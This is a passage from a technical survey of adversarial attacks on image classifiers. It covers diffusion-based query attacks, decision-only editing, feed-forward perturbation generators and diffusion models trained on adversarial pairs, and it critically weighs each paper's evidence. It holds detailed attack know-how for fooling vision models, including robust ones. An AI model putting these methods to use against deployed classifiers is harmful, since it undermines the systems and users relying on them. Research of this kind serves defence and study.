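The two-pixel classifier, which computes four times the first value minus three times the second, shows why this works. With pixel values of 120 and 100, the total is 180. Raising both pixels by one level gives 181, a change of 1. Raising the first and lowering the second gives 187, a change of 7. Multiplying each direction by its change and adding the results gives 1 × (1, 1) + 7 × (1, −1) = (8, −6), which is twice the true gradient, (4, −3). Two extra queries were enough because the image had only two values.

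The gradient estimate is rough when it uses far fewer random directions than there are values. For $q$ random directions among $m$ values, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{q/(q+m)}$, where 1 is perfect agreement. Thirty directions give a cosine of about 0.01 for the 150,528 pixel values of a 224 by 224 image, but about 0.1 for the 3,136 values of its latent. Searching in the compressed space therefore gives a much more accurate estimate for the same number of queries.

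The attack inverts the photograph through the last 5 steps of a 20-step Stable Diffusion sampler. It then alternates between perturbing the latent and denoising it by one step until the latent is clean, for six rounds of perturbation. In each round it sends up to 120 decoded images to the victim model, or up to 720 in total, and moves the latent in signed steps by at most 0.1 per value. A round ends early if the victim mislabels an image. The attack does not limit the final change in pixels, so the results are unrestricted adversarial examples.

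Alternating between queries and denoising makes the attack stronger and faster. Chen and colleagues also tried using all the queries on the first noisy latent, which requires running all the remaining denoising steps for every query. With 360 queries, this reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 34.5% and took 39.8 seconds per image, while alternating reduced it to 21.8% and took 6.4 seconds.

The main test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and eleven victim models: five convolutional networks, four vision transformers and two MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolution nor attention. The query attack used up to 720 queries per image and cut average accuracy from 89.4% to 12.1%. The best transfer attack, the version of APA that computes exact gradients, cut it to 17.7%. The query attack's images also had a better FID, 59.6 against 72.0 for APA. The original photographs had an FID of 57.8.

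The two attackers have different access, since APA never contacts the victim. With 360 queries, the query attack left 21.3% accuracy and did worse than APA. With 720, it did better on ten of the eleven victims and slightly worse on the transformer Swin-B. Its lead was largest on the two MLP-Mixers, where it left about 5% and APA left 17% to 20%. APA's 17.7% is also an average over surrogates, and an attacker who chose a surrogate similar to the victim, or used several at once, would probably do better.

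The query attack did even better on four classifiers trained to resist attacks, cutting their average accuracy from 83.2% to 9.6%, while APA cut it to 16.5%. The victim's outputs reflect how training changed its decision boundary, so the search adapts to those changes.

Not every way of using the answers works. Chen and colleagues adapted six existing query attacks, and the four best left between 12.1% and 16.7%. SimBA left 70.8%. It changes one latent value at a time, so with 720 queries it can try less than a quarter of the 3,136 values.

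### How much the diffusion model's own knowledge adds

Chen and colleagues also tried to use what Stable Diffusion has learned about classes. In adaptive-target guidance, the attack queries the victim model for its second-ranked class at each step and adds classifier-free guidance towards that class. The attack needs only the class name from the victim because it uses the diffusion model to compute the guidance direction. In target-search guidance, the attack instead uses queries to look for a small change to the encoding of the original prompt.

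They then switched the parts on and off. The query counts below are upper limits that follow from the attack's settings.

| Parts in use | Queries per image | ResNet-50 accuracy | ViT-B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up guidance only | 5 | 85.2% | 88.8% |
| Prompt search only | 305 | 67.9% | 76.7% |
| Latent search only | 360 | 20.8% | 24.0% |
| Latent search and runner-up guidance | 365 | 14.2% | 17.3% |
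| Latent search and prompt search | 665 | 13.9% | 18.7% |

This is good evidence for the information argument. The diffusion model had little effect on either victim when guided by what it had learned about the runner-up class, and even that attack used five answers. Some of the small effect may come from inverting and regenerating the photographs. The prompt search used nearly as many queries as the latent search but achieved much less, so the number of queries isn't the only thing that matters.

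Varying only the number of queries, with the same diffusion model and sampler, gives even clearer evidence. Average accuracy across ResNet-50 and ViT-B fell from 53.9% with 180 queries to 22.4% with 360 and 7.4% with 1,440, while image quality hardly changed.

However, the 85.2% depends on the strength of the guidance. Chen and colleagues gave the runner-up class a weight of 1.5 and the correct class 2.5, and allowed changes only in the last five denoising steps. A much larger weight would surely change more labels, but it would do so by making the image show the other class.

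A toy experiment in the same paper illustrates the problem, using points in a plane instead of images. The points belong to three overlapping clouds, one per class. Queries alone fooled the victim in 10% of runs, while runner-up guidance fooled it in all of them. The higher success rate may be misleading, because a point that moves into another class's cloud may have become a typical member of that class. Something similar can happen with photographs, so the guidance has to stay weak.

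The guidance is still worthwhile when used with the latent search. At a weight of 2.5 and 120 queries per round, it lowered average accuracy over the eleven victims from 12.1% to 6.1% but raised FID from 59.6 to 67.4. It seems to help most when queries have already brought the image close to the victim's boundary.

### One bit at a time

Some systems reveal only whether they accept an image. Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, built an attack for this case, AdvDiffEdit, which replaces the gradient with trial and error:

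1. Add random noise to the photograph's latent, at first 30% of the way through the noising schedule.
2. Compute the clean estimate with one pass through the denoising network, decode it and ask the victim whether the label has changed.
3. Try up to 50 different noise samples. If none works, add more noise, up to a limit of 60%.
4. When a sample works, try small random changes to it, and keep those that bring the image closer to the original without losing the wrong label.
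5. Denoise fully and check the final image. If the correct label has come back, start another pass from the new image with less noise.

The attack used about 1,000 queries and 24.1 seconds per image and fooled ResNet-50 on 96.8% of images. The same images fooled three other networks 59.5% of the time, close to DiffAttack's 61.7%. HopSkipJump, a pixel attack that also uses only the victim's decisions, had a transfer rate of 7.1% after 5,000 queries.

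AdvDiffEdit has less information than gradient attacks, so it compensates with larger edits. When Wang and Cullina skipped the refinement in step 4 and limited the noise to 30% of the schedule, its success rate fell from 97.3% to 5.6%. They note that gradient attacks often still succeed at such low strengths because they can find fine noise that a random search almost never finds.

The high success rate is therefore weaker evidence of steering than it seems. If each random edit had only a 7% chance of changing the victim's label, at least one of 50 independent edits would do so 97% of the time. The attack would then be using the victim's answers only to pick out edits that happened to work. Heavily edited pictures can be hard for any network to classify, which would also explain the good transfer. It would help to know the victim's error rate on a single random edit at each strength, and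 whether people still see the original class, but Wang and Cullina report neither.

More sophisticated methods that use decisions also have problems. Chen and colleagues adapted HopSkipJump to their diffusion latents. The search starts from an image the victim already labels differently from the photograph, then moves along the boundary of the correct class to get as close to the photograph as possible. ResNet-50's accuracy was 37.9% after 360 queries and 45.2% after 7,200, so the attack got weaker with more queries. The final images were so close to the boundary that rounding their pixels to whole numbers often restored the correct label. When the attack used the victim's probabilities instead of its decisions, 360 queries lowered accuracy to 20.8%.

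### A "black-box" attack that uses gradients

The attack in *TAIGen* (Roy, Jain and colleagues, 2025) needs gradients, even though the paper calls it a "training-free black-box method". It is training-free because it uses an existing diffusion model without changing the weights. The term "black-box" applies only in the sense that the attack transfers from a surrogate to a victim model that it never queries.

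On ImageNet, TAIGen intervenes in about 20 of 100 denoising steps. At each one, it takes 20 signed-gradient steps with momentum to raise the surrogate's loss, for a total of about 400 gradients per image. It then blends the result with the sampler's own image through two masks. The mask for the red channel comes from the diffusion model's attention map. The mask for green and blue is a GradCAM saliency map for a randomly chosen wrong class. Computing this map takes another gradient, at the surrogate's last convolutional layer. Roy and colleagues confirm that the attack uses the source classifier's gradients, and they describe their CIFAR-10 experiments as white-box.

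With ResNet-34 as the surrogate, TAIGen fooled ResNet-34 on 68.8% of images, but VGG-11 on 91.6% and SqueezeNet on 96.4%. PGD showed the usual transfer pattern, fooling ResNet-34 on 100% of images, VGG-11 on 46.6% and SqueezeNet on 52.6%. An attack that exploits what it learned from its surrogate should not do so much better on other networks. Regenerating the photograph probably damages it in ways that weaker networks can't handle, whatever the gradients contribute. Regenerating the same photographs without an attack would show how large this effect is.

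The comparison with PGD is also uneven. Both attacks have a nominal budget of 4/255, but in TAIGen this limits the signed steps within each denoising step, not the total change to the final image. In a test on faces with the same budget, the reported signal-to-noise ratio of 29.19 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 9/255, more than twice the maximum allowed for any pixel under PGD.

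### A search for every image

An attack that doesn't use gradients can still be instance-specific. Like SPSA, the query attacks described here run a new search for every image. Attacking 10,000 photographs could take 7.2 million queries with the method of Chen and colleagues and about 10 million with AdvDiffEdit. Wang and Cullina point out that real systems often limit queries tightly. TAIGen avoids queries but would compute about 4 million surrogate gradients for the same photographs.

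These attacks are limited to single images because they don't reuse the query results from one image when attacking the next. An attacker who used the same queries to train a perturbation generator, and then froze its weights, would have an instance-agnostic attack that never used the victim model's gradients.

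## Perturbation generators before diffusion models

From 2017 onwards, researchers built perturbation generators from ordinary feed-forward networks, in which data flows once from input to output.

### The training loop

Most of these attacks train the generator $G$ by repeating four steps:

1. Pass a batch of photographs through $G$, which returns an array the same size as each photograph.
2. Bring the array within the perturbation budget and add it to the photograph to get $x'$.
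3. Feed $x'$ to a surrogate $f$ with frozen weights and compute the attack loss.
4. Backpropagate through the surrogate into the generator, and update only the generator's weights $\theta$.

The chain rule shows what the fourth step uses:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'}\cdot\frac{\partial x'}{\partial G}\cdot\frac{\partial G}{\partial \theta}$$

The factor $\partial L/\partial x'$ is the same per-pixel gradient that FGSM uses to change one image. The training loop uses it to change weights that all images share.

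The factor $\partial x'/\partial G$ depends on how the attack enforces the budget. Poursaeed and colleagues scale the whole array. If its largest entry is 32 levels and the budget is 16, they halve every entry, so a 4 becomes a 2. Clipping would cut the 32 to 16 and leave the 4 unchanged, but the clipped entry would have a slope of zero and contribute nothing to that training step. Yang and colleagues use $\epsilon \tanh(G)$, which keeps every change below the budget. With a budget of 16 levels, a raw output of 1.5 gives a change of 14.5 levels, and the slope there is still 18% of its maximum.

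### Fooling a known classifier

Poursaeed and colleagues trained their attack, GAP, with the victim model's own gradients. With a perturbation budget of 10/255, it changed 80.8% of labels on VGG-16 and 98.3% on Inception-v3, in a single pass that took 0.28 milliseconds per image. A fixed universal pattern from the same kind of network did slightly better on VGG-16, at 83.7%. Since a generator that takes the image as input can also return a fixed pattern, the image-specific attack's lower rate must come from imperfect training. Image-specific perturbations did much better in targeted attacks on Inception-v3, with an average success rate of 89.1% over ten random target classes, compared with 52.0% for fixed patterns.

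Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a second network, a discriminator, which learns to tell perturbed images from real ones. Their generator, AdvGAN, minimises

$$L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\, \max\big(0, \|G(x)\|_2 - b\big)$$

where $L_{\text{GAN}}$ is low when the discriminator can't tell the difference, and the last term penalises perturbations longer than $b$. On handwritten digits, AdvGAN's success rate was 98.3% with the discriminator and 91.1% without it. Poursaeed and colleagues also tried a discriminator, for universal perturbations, and got worse results. Later generators mostly do without one. Confusingly, several later papers use "discriminator" for the frozen classifier.

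An attacker who can only query the victim can still use AdvGAN, by training a copy of the victim on its output probabilities and then training the generator against the copy. When Xiao and colleagues trained the copy only on ordinary photographs, the attack fooled a CIFAR-10 ResNet 10.3% of the time. When they alternated between training the generator and querying the victim on the generator's latest images, the rate rose to 78.5%, evidently because a copy can match the victim on ordinary photographs but differ from it on adversarial ones.

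AdvGAN is best known for taking first place in a public challenge to attack a robust digit classifier without access to its weights, although the classifier still labelled 92.76% of the attacked digits correctly.

### Losses that transfer better

*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* changes the loss for untargeted attacks. Later papers call its method CDA. Let $a$ and $a'$ be the surrogate's logits, the raw scores behind its probabilities, for the clean and perturbed images. CDA maximises the cross-entropy of the difference:

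$$L_{\text{rel}} = -\log \frac{e^{a'_y - a_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k - a_k}}$$

The relativistic loss helps because its gradient is large even before a perturbation has any effect. With ordinary cross-entropy, the slope with respect to the correct class's logit is $p - 1$, where $p$ is that class's probability. If the surrogate assigns the correct label a probability of 0.999, the slope is −0.001, so the images it classifies most confidently barely affect the update. With the relativistic loss, if the perturbation has no effect yet, all 1,000 logit differences are zero, so the fraction inside the logarithm is 1/1,000 and the slope is −0.999.

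In a test with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and paintings as training images, the new loss raised the fooling rate on DenseNet-121 from 66.5% to 75.2%. But the baseline was plain cross-entropy, whereas GAP uses its logarithm, which divides the slope by the loss. At 99.9% confidence, the cross-entropy loss and its slope are both about 0.001 in magnitude, so GAP's slope is already close to −1. CDA's advantage over GAP may therefore be smaller than the ablation suggests.

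CDA became known for its cross-domain test, in which generators trained on paintings, comics or medical images fooled ImageNet classifiers on up to about 99% of photographs. The surrogate in those runs was an ImageNet classifier, and only the generator's training images came from other domains. A harder test used a surrogate trained to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. With this surrogate and a budget of 10/255, a generator trained on paintings changed 31.5% of ResNet-50's labels and one trained on X-rays changed 22.0%, compared with 18.1% for random Gaussian noise. The success rate of about 88% for X-rays cited in the paper's conclusion was measured on VGG-19 at a budget of 32/255, where noise alone reaches 61%. A generator can thus learn from unrelated images, but it needs a surrogate that has learned a task close to the victim's.

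Nakka and Salzmann, in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, dropped the surrogate's labels altogether. Their method, LTP, reads the activations $f_\ell$ at one of the surrogate's middle layers and trains the generator to maximise

$$\| f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(x') \|^2$$

"Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations" (LTP) argues that early layers respond to edges and colours, which only a large perturbation can disrupt, and that late layers respond to whole objects in ways that differ between networks. Middle layers respond to textures, and do so similarly in many networks. In tests on each block of layers in five networks, perturbations that targeted the middle layers nearly always transferred best. LTP fooled other networks on 86.8% of images on average, compared with 76.5% for CDA and 73.5% for GAP.

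The evidence that attacking middle layers works better is stronger than the evidence for why it does. Nakka and Salzmann measured how similarly two networks represent the same images, on a scale where 1 means equivalent. The middle layers they attack in ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 scored 0.76 and the deepest layers they sampled scored 0.74, so similarity alone can't explain the advantage.

For targeted attacks, Naseer and colleagues trained the generator to imitate real images of the target class. Suppose a surrogate typically rates a photograph of a fire truck as 90% fire truck, 6% tow truck and 4% other things. Cross-entropy is lowest at 100% fire truck, which the generator may reach by exploiting the surrogate's peculiarities. Naseer and colleagues' method, TTP, minimises

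$$D_{KL}(P' \,\|\, Q) + D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P')$$

where $P'$ is the surrogate's output for a perturbed photograph, $Q$ is its output for a real image of the target class, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two distributions are. The generator therefore has to reproduce the smaller similarities as well. The full loss repeats this comparison on rotated, cropped and recoloured copies, and also matches how images within a batch resemble one another. Training used 50,000 photographs to perturb and 1,300 images of the target class.

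With VGG-19 as the surrogate and the usual perturbation budget, TTP made ResNet-50 predict the target class for 45.9% of images, compared with 16.2% for CDA and 15.8% for GAP. In an ablation on a harder victim model, matching the distributions gave more than twice the success rate of GAP and CDA, and adding the altered copies raised it by another large margin. TTP doesn't need a surrogate trained with the target label, so it also works with one trained on unlabelled images.

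### One generator for many target classes

GAP, CDA and TTP need a separate generator for each target class. Naseer and colleagues trained 100 generators for a test with 100 target classes, and an attacker would need 1,000 to be able to target any ImageNet class. A multi-target generator avoids this by taking the target class as a second input. MAN, an early example, covered all 1,000 classes with one network, but according to Yang and colleagues, its developers found that so many classes made transfer hard.

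Yang and colleagues' own generator, C-GSP, uses a small network to turn the class number into a vector. It copies this vector to every position in the image's feature map, and the remaining layers turn the combined map into a perturbation. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, one C-GSP generator for eight target classes averaged a 51.1% success rate on six other networks, while eight separate CDA generators averaged 45.1%. Sharing a generator among a few classes therefore need not lower the success rate, although C-GSP also benefits from its tanh projection and from smoothing during training.

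The success rate fell as Yang and colleagues added more classes. To cover all 1,000, they trained 20 generators with 50 classes each, and the average success rate on the same six networks was 29.1%. They grouped dissimilar classes together because similar classes interfered with each other when they shared a generator. They measured similarity by comparing the surrogate's last-layer weights for each class.

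*CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) replaces the class number, which carries no information about what the class looks like, with text. Its generator, CGNC, uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to encode the phrase "a photo of a" followed by the class name. CGNC mixes a compressed version of this encoding into the image features and supplies the full version to the decoder through cross-attention. To target a single class, Fang and colleagues fix the text and continue training. This made attacks on some classes less effective because the perturbation concentrated on a few regions. Blanking random patches of the perturbation during the extra training largely solved the problem.

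Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2026), argue that C-GSP and CGNC still put too little of the target class in the image. They distinguish feature quality, how complete the added features are, from feature quantity, how much of the image they cover. The earlier generators' perturbations for "barometer" lacked the pointer and scale, and those for "fig" put most of the figs near the image's edge. To show why this matters, Liu and colleagues altered real images. Hiding the buttons of a trench coat made ResNet-152 classify it as a "lab coat", and pasting more sea lions into a photograph raised the probability of "sea lion" from 0.87 to 0.99. These are single examples, and they involve visible objects rather than faint perturbations.

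They blame the class input, which is a vector and so has no spatial layout. Their generator, TGAF, uses Stable Diffusion to turn a description of each target class into a small two-dimensional latent. Stable Diffusion is used only once per class, before training, and an ordinary feed-forward network still produces the perturbation. During training, TGAF also divides the perturbation into a 3 × 3 grid and blanks two blocks at random, so the remaining blocks must be enough to make the classifier predict the target class.

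The table gives average targeted success on nine networks other than the surrogate, calculated from Liu and colleagues' results for eight target classes. For comparison, it includes Everywhere, a 2025 attack that optimises each image separately.

| Attack | Surrogate: Inception-v3 | Surrogate: ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere (per image) | 33.9% | 48.5% |
| C-GSP | 43.3% | 40.3% |
| CGNC | 46.9% | 53.9% |
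| TGAF without blanking | Not reported | 53.2% |
| TGAF with CGNC's blanking | 51.3% | Not reported |
| TGAF | 61.4% | 59.1% |

TGAF is clearly the best of these, but its two-dimensional latent may not be the reason. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, TGAF without blanking did no better than CGNC. With Inception-v3, replacing TGAF's blanking with CGNC's removed about 10 percentage points of TGAF's 14.5-point lead over CGNC. Training CGNC with TGAF's blanking would be the clearest test.

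C-GSP's entries for DenseNet-121 are identical to those Yang and colleagues reported for DenseNet-201, so that column may compare attacks on two different networks. Leaving it out doesn't change the ranking of the three generators.

DiffPure, a purifier based on a diffusion model, cut TGAF's success rate below 1% on every network. Liu and colleagues point out that purification can also damage the original content, so the classifiers may not have recovered the correct label.

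### Why generators transfer

One proposed reason is that training over many images averages out the quirks of any single image. Suppose the surrogate's gradient has one component along a feature that other networks share and another along a quirk. These components are 1 and 3 at one photograph, and 1 and −3 at the next. An attack on either photograph alone mostly follows the quirk. A generator that makes the same change to both receives an average gradient of 1 and 0, so it learns to change only the shared feature.

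The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Nakka and Salzmann used LTP's loss in two ways, with the same surrogates and a budget of 10/255. Perturbations optimised for each image with PGD fooled other networks 41.8% of the time on average, while those from a trained generator fooled them 86.8% of the time. Both methods fooled the surrogate on at least 94% of images, so the difference lies in transfer. However, PGD ran for only 10 steps, without momentum or any other technique for improving transfer. A generator's convolutional layers also naturally produce regular, repeated patterns, so averaging isn't the only difference between the methods. Training generators on 1, 100 and 10,000 images would be a better test. Nakka and Salzmann varied the number of training images and found that success levelled off at around 5,000, which fits the averaging explanation but doesn't prove it.

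It takes several surrogates to remove a quirk that one surrogate shows on every image, because averaging over images can't remove it. When Naseer and colleagues trained TTP through four VGG networks instead of one, its targeted success rate on ResNet-152 rose from 27.2% to 50.8%.

The other proposed reason is that the perturbations contain features of the target class, which any competent classifier will recognise. Poursaeed and colleagues noticed that their targeted perturbations looked like the target class. Yang and colleagues tested this by stretching 1,000 of C-GSP's perturbations to the full pixel range and feeding them to classifiers without the photographs. Although the generator's surrogate was Inception-v3, the mean probability of the target class was 0.46 on DenseNet-201, 0.44 on Inception-v4 and 0.35 on ResNet-152. For perturbations from a per-image momentum attack, the mean probability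 was below 0.01.

This is good evidence that the patterns contain features that other networks respond to. But stretching makes the patterns about eight times stronger, so the result doesn't show that the same features decide the label when they are faint and overlaid on a photograph. The explanation also can't cover untargeted generators such as LTP, which transfer well without a target class to imitate.

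The two explanations are compatible. If a perturbation has to produce "fire truck" on thousands of unrelated photographs, drawing parts of a fire truck is an obvious solution, so averaging may lead the generator to the target's features. But Everywhere's results suggest that averaging isn't necessary, since it optimises each image separately and still transferred better than C-GSP with ResNet-152 as the surrogate.

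### What limits these generators

Feed-forward generators tend to produce similar perturbations for different images. Poursaeed and colleagues observed that their untargeted generator converged on simple patterns that changed the prediction for most images. Nakka and Salzmann found that LTP's patterns strongly affect a few of the surrogate's filters and suppress the others or leave them unchanged. Training minimises an average loss, so once a simple pattern works on most images, adapting it to the rest reduces the loss only slightly.

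Covering many target classes remains difficult. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop in success to the limited capacity of a single generator, but their experiment varied the number of classes, not the size of the network. The interference between similar classes suggests that part of the problem is how the classes share weights. CGNC and TGAF give the generator a richer description of the target, but the generator is still a fairly small network that learns only from the surrogate's gradients.

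The generator also has to produce the whole perturbation in one pass. A pretrained diffusion model is much larger, can build up its output over several passes, and has already learned what many classes look like. TGAF uses that knowledge only to describe the target class. An attacker has to train a diffusion model to produce perturbations before using it as the generator.

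## Training a diffusion model on pairs of clean and adversarial images

An attacker can train a diffusion model on existing adversarial images so that it generates more like them. In *Boosting Black-box Attack to Deep Neural Networks with Conditional Diffusion Models* (2023), Renyang Liu, Wei Zhou and colleagues use this approach in an attack called CDMA.

### How CDMA works

1. Run a white-box attack such as PGD on surrogates, using the images of a training set. Store each adversarial image $x^{adv}$ with its clean original $x$.
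2. Train a diffusion model to reproduce the adversarial images, with the clean image as an extra input.
3. To attack a new image, start from pure noise and denoise it with the new image as the extra input. Clip the result to the perturbation budget.

The training loss is the usual noise-prediction loss, applied to a noisy version of the adversarial image:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| n - n_\theta(x_t^{adv},\, t,\, x) \big\|^2, \qquad x_t^{adv} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x^{adv} + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; n$$

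The extra input $x$ already contains almost all of the adversarial image, so the network mainly has to learn the perturbation. It has no input for a target class, so a targeted attack needs training pairs made for that target, and presumably a separate model for each target.

This is regression-based training in Amos's sense, but a diffusion model can produce one of several good perturbations instead of averaging them into a useless one. CDMA's denoised estimate starts near the average, but the sample moves towards one of the perturbations as the noise decreases. Another run may end at a different one, so the attacker can get several perturbations for the same image.

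Clipping is necessary because the model redraws the whole image and may change some pixels by more than the budget.

CDMA trains with 2,000 noise levels, but the attack takes 50 denoising steps. Liu, Zhou and colleagues also tried 10 steps against ResNet-50, with up to ten queries per image. The success rate was about 80% to 90% with a cosine noise schedule and 40% to 60% with a linear one.

### No gradients at attack time

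CDMA uses gradients from surrogate classifiers only to make the pairs of clean and adversarial images. The diffusion model's training loss doesn't include a classifier, so the attacker no longer needs the surrogates once the pairs are made.

At attack time, the attacker sees at most the victim model's predicted label. If the label is still correct, the attacker runs the sampler again, up to a limit of 1,000 queries. The label doesn't affect what the next sample looks like. But repeated sampling is still a crude search for each image, so CDMA is purely instance-agnostic only when the attacker uses the first sample without checking it.

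CDMA therefore contradicts Chen and colleagues' claim in the Dual-Flow paper that all earlier diffusion attacks needed gradients at attack time. It appeared more than a year before that paper, which does not cite it. CDMA also learns differently from Dual-Flow, which trains through a surrogate model's loss.

### Test results

Liu, Zhou and colleagues made the pairs with three surrogate models, VGG-13, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. The victim models were VGG-19, Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169. For each dataset, they attacked 1,000 random test images. The table gives the range over the four victim models at a budget of 16/255, with up to 1,000 queries per image.

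| Dataset | Untargeted success | Mean queries | Targeted success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5–99.7% | 1.6–5.3 | 91.7–95.5% | 7.5–27.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 98.7–99.6% | 4.3–6.9 | 74.0–83.4% | 24.3–70.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 99.6–99.8% | 3.8–7.3 | 78.0–85.1% | 17.8–46.0 |

The median number of queries was one in every case except targeted attacks on VGG-19 with CIFAR-100, where it was two. The paper's abstract also claims over 99% success for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, which contradicts its results. With the perturbation budget halved to 8/255, untargeted success stayed above 90% on every victim model and dataset.

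CDMA's main advantage is that it needs few queries. In targeted attacks on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, it succeeded on 94.7% of images with 7.5 queries on average. GFCS, which combines surrogate gradients with queries for each image, had the same three surrogates and succeeded on 93.4% of images with 95.5 queries on average.

In a separate test, Liu, Zhou and colleagues drew one sample per image without querying any victim model. On average, these samples succeeded more than 80% of the time on CIFAR-10 and more than 60% on the other two datasets. If every sample had an independent 60% chance of success, five samples would be enough for 99% of images, and the mean would be 1.7 queries. The actual means are several times higher, so the chance must vary a lot between images, with most succeeding on the first attempt and a few needing many.

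The unchecked rates may also include images that the victims misclassified before any attack. The paper defines an attack as starting from an image that the victim labels correctly, but its description of the experiments mentions only random sampling. The victims' accuracy on clean images was 67% to 78% on CIFAR-100 and 56% to 66% on Tiny-ImageNet. If the misclassified images were included, a rate just above 60% on Tiny-ImageNet would be much less impressive, because the victims already got 34% to 44% of the images wrong.

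Another test applied models trained on CIFAR-10 or Tiny-ImageNet to STL-10, Caltech-256, Places-365 and the face dataset CelebA. At 16/255, CDMA succeeded on at least 99.4% of images, with an average of 1.6 to 6.4 queries. These success rates are hard to interpret. Faces have no correct label among the classes of CIFAR-10 or Tiny-ImageNet, so if the victim models used those classes, CDMA only had to change an arbitrary prediction.

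All four victim models in these tests are convolutional networks, and all but Inception-v3 belong to the same family as a surrogate. CDMA fooled Inception-v3 about as often as the others in untargeted attacks. Li, Wang and colleagues later tested CDMA against transformers (see below) and found it somewhat weaker.

### Can a copy beat the original attack?

CDMA's loss measures how closely the output resembles an existing perturbation, not whether it fools a classifier. The two-pixel classifier from the background section computes four times the first value minus three times the second. PGD darkens the first pixel and brightens the second by 16 levels each, which lowers the total by 112. A copy that darkens the first pixel by only 8 levels but matches PGD on the second lowers the total by 80. A copy that matches PGD on the first pixel but brightens the second by only 8 lowers it by 88. Both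 copies have the same squared error, although the first is a weaker attack.

A diffusion model trained to imitate an attack could still outperform it on new classifiers. Pairs from several surrogates expose the model to more than one network's weaknesses, and training on many images may average out the quirks of single photographs, as it seems to do for feed-forward generators. An attacker who checks the predicted label can also discard failures. One could test whether the model outperforms the original white-box attack by running that attack on the test images and feeding the results directly to the victim classifiers. The nine baselines in the main tests don't include this comparison, so CDMA's high success rates don't establish that it improves on the attacks it copies.

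The comparison with AdvGAN, a 2018 generator trained with a discriminator, also suggests that much of CDMA's strength comes from repeated sampling. Liu, Zhou and colleagues found that AdvGAN had the higher success rate in some cases. But more queries raised only CDMA's success rate, because it could generate a different image each time.

Some of CDMA's untargeted success may come from copying errors rather than from imitating adversarial images. Because CDMA redraws the whole image, the final perturbation includes any errors the model makes in copying the original. These errors are probably larger on unfamiliar datasets, which could help explain why CDMA needed so few queries there. Testing a model trained on pairs of identical clean images would show how much they contribute. Copying errors can't explain the targeted results, because more than half the CIFAR-10 images got the chosen label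 on the first attempt, and random errors would rarely cause that.

### Joint attention distillation

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Danger Zone*, adapt the idea to latent diffusion and to attacks on convolutional networks and transformers. Their method, joint attention distillation (JAD), makes adversarial images with a momentum attack on VGG-16 and on the transformer ViT-B. Starting from Stable Diffusion, it then trains a denoising network on the latents of these images.

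The new element is a map $A$ of the image regions that influence both surrogates' predictions. JAD computes a Grad-CAM map for VGG-16 and an attention map for ViT-B, giving deeper layers more weight. It then averages the two maps, weighting each in proportion to its mean intensity. If the mean is 0.2 for VGG-16's map and 0.3 for ViT-B's, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6.

Training adds three terms to the noise-prediction loss:

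$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}} = 1 - \cos(A_G, A), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{pert}} = 1 - \sum_{i} \tilde M_i \tilde A_i, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{region}} = \big\|(z^{adv} - z)\odot(1-A)\big\|_1$$

The first aligns the denoising network's own attention map $A_G$ with $A$. The second is meant to concentrate the perturbation in the important regions, and the third is meant to limit changes elsewhere. The tildes mean that each map is rescaled to sum to 1.

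As defined in the paper, two of these terms don't have their intended effect. $M$ is the difference between the predicted and true Gaussian noise, so the second term concentrates the network's prediction errors, not the adversarial perturbation. In the third term, $z$ and $z^{adv}$ are the latents of the stored clean and adversarial images. Neither depends on the network's weights, so the term has no gradient with respect to them and can't affect training.

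The attack procedure is also less instance-agnostic than the paper's introduction suggests. Li and colleagues first describe a single run of the generator that needs no surrogate, but their section on inference describes a search for each image, which draws several candidates at every denoising step and keeps the one with the highest loss on the victim. Their printed algorithm matches neither description. It estimates gradients with surrogates, adjusts the latent and queries the victim for a label, but never calls the trained diffusion model. JAD as tested therefore seems to be a per-image search, perhaps one that uses a trained generator.

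On ImageNet, JAD's untargeted attacks succeeded 95.3% to 100% of the time across six victim models. Its targeted attacks succeeded about 94% of the time on the three convolutional networks and 47% to 57% of the time on the three transformers. Li and colleagues report a median of one query, but they also say each round evaluates five candidates on the victim, so the count probably refers to rounds. The nominal budget of 16/255 is also uncertain, because the algorithm applies it to the latent, where it doesn't limit the change in pixels.

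Li and colleagues compared JAD with CDMA, which they ran themselves with VGG-16 as the only surrogate. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10.

| Victim | CDMA, untargeted | JAD, untargeted | CDMA, targeted | JAD, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 83.6% | 83.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 99.7% | 98.5% | 80.2% | 83.6% |
| Swin-T | 94.1% | 97.2% | 80.1% | 82.6% |
| ViT-S | 92.1% | 95.2% | 61.2% | 80.7% |
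| DeiT-B | 90.6% | 93.6% | 64.9% | 78.3% |

JAD's advantage is largest in targeted attacks on ViT-S and DeiT-B, two transformers close in design to its second surrogate, ViT-B. The extra surrogate alone might explain this, with no contribution from the attention losses. Training CDMA on pairs from both VGG-16 and ViT-B would separate the two effects. CDMA may also have underperformed in this run. Its targeted success rate on the CIFAR-100 ResNet-50 was 32.2%, compared with 82.8% in the original paper, which used three surrogates.

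JAD's ablations only weakly support the attention losses. Attack success fell when Li and colleagues raised the attention weight from 0 to 1, peaked at a weight of 5, and was mostly lower at 10 and 20. They also tried using attention maps during the attack, but dropped them because some attacks worked better without them.

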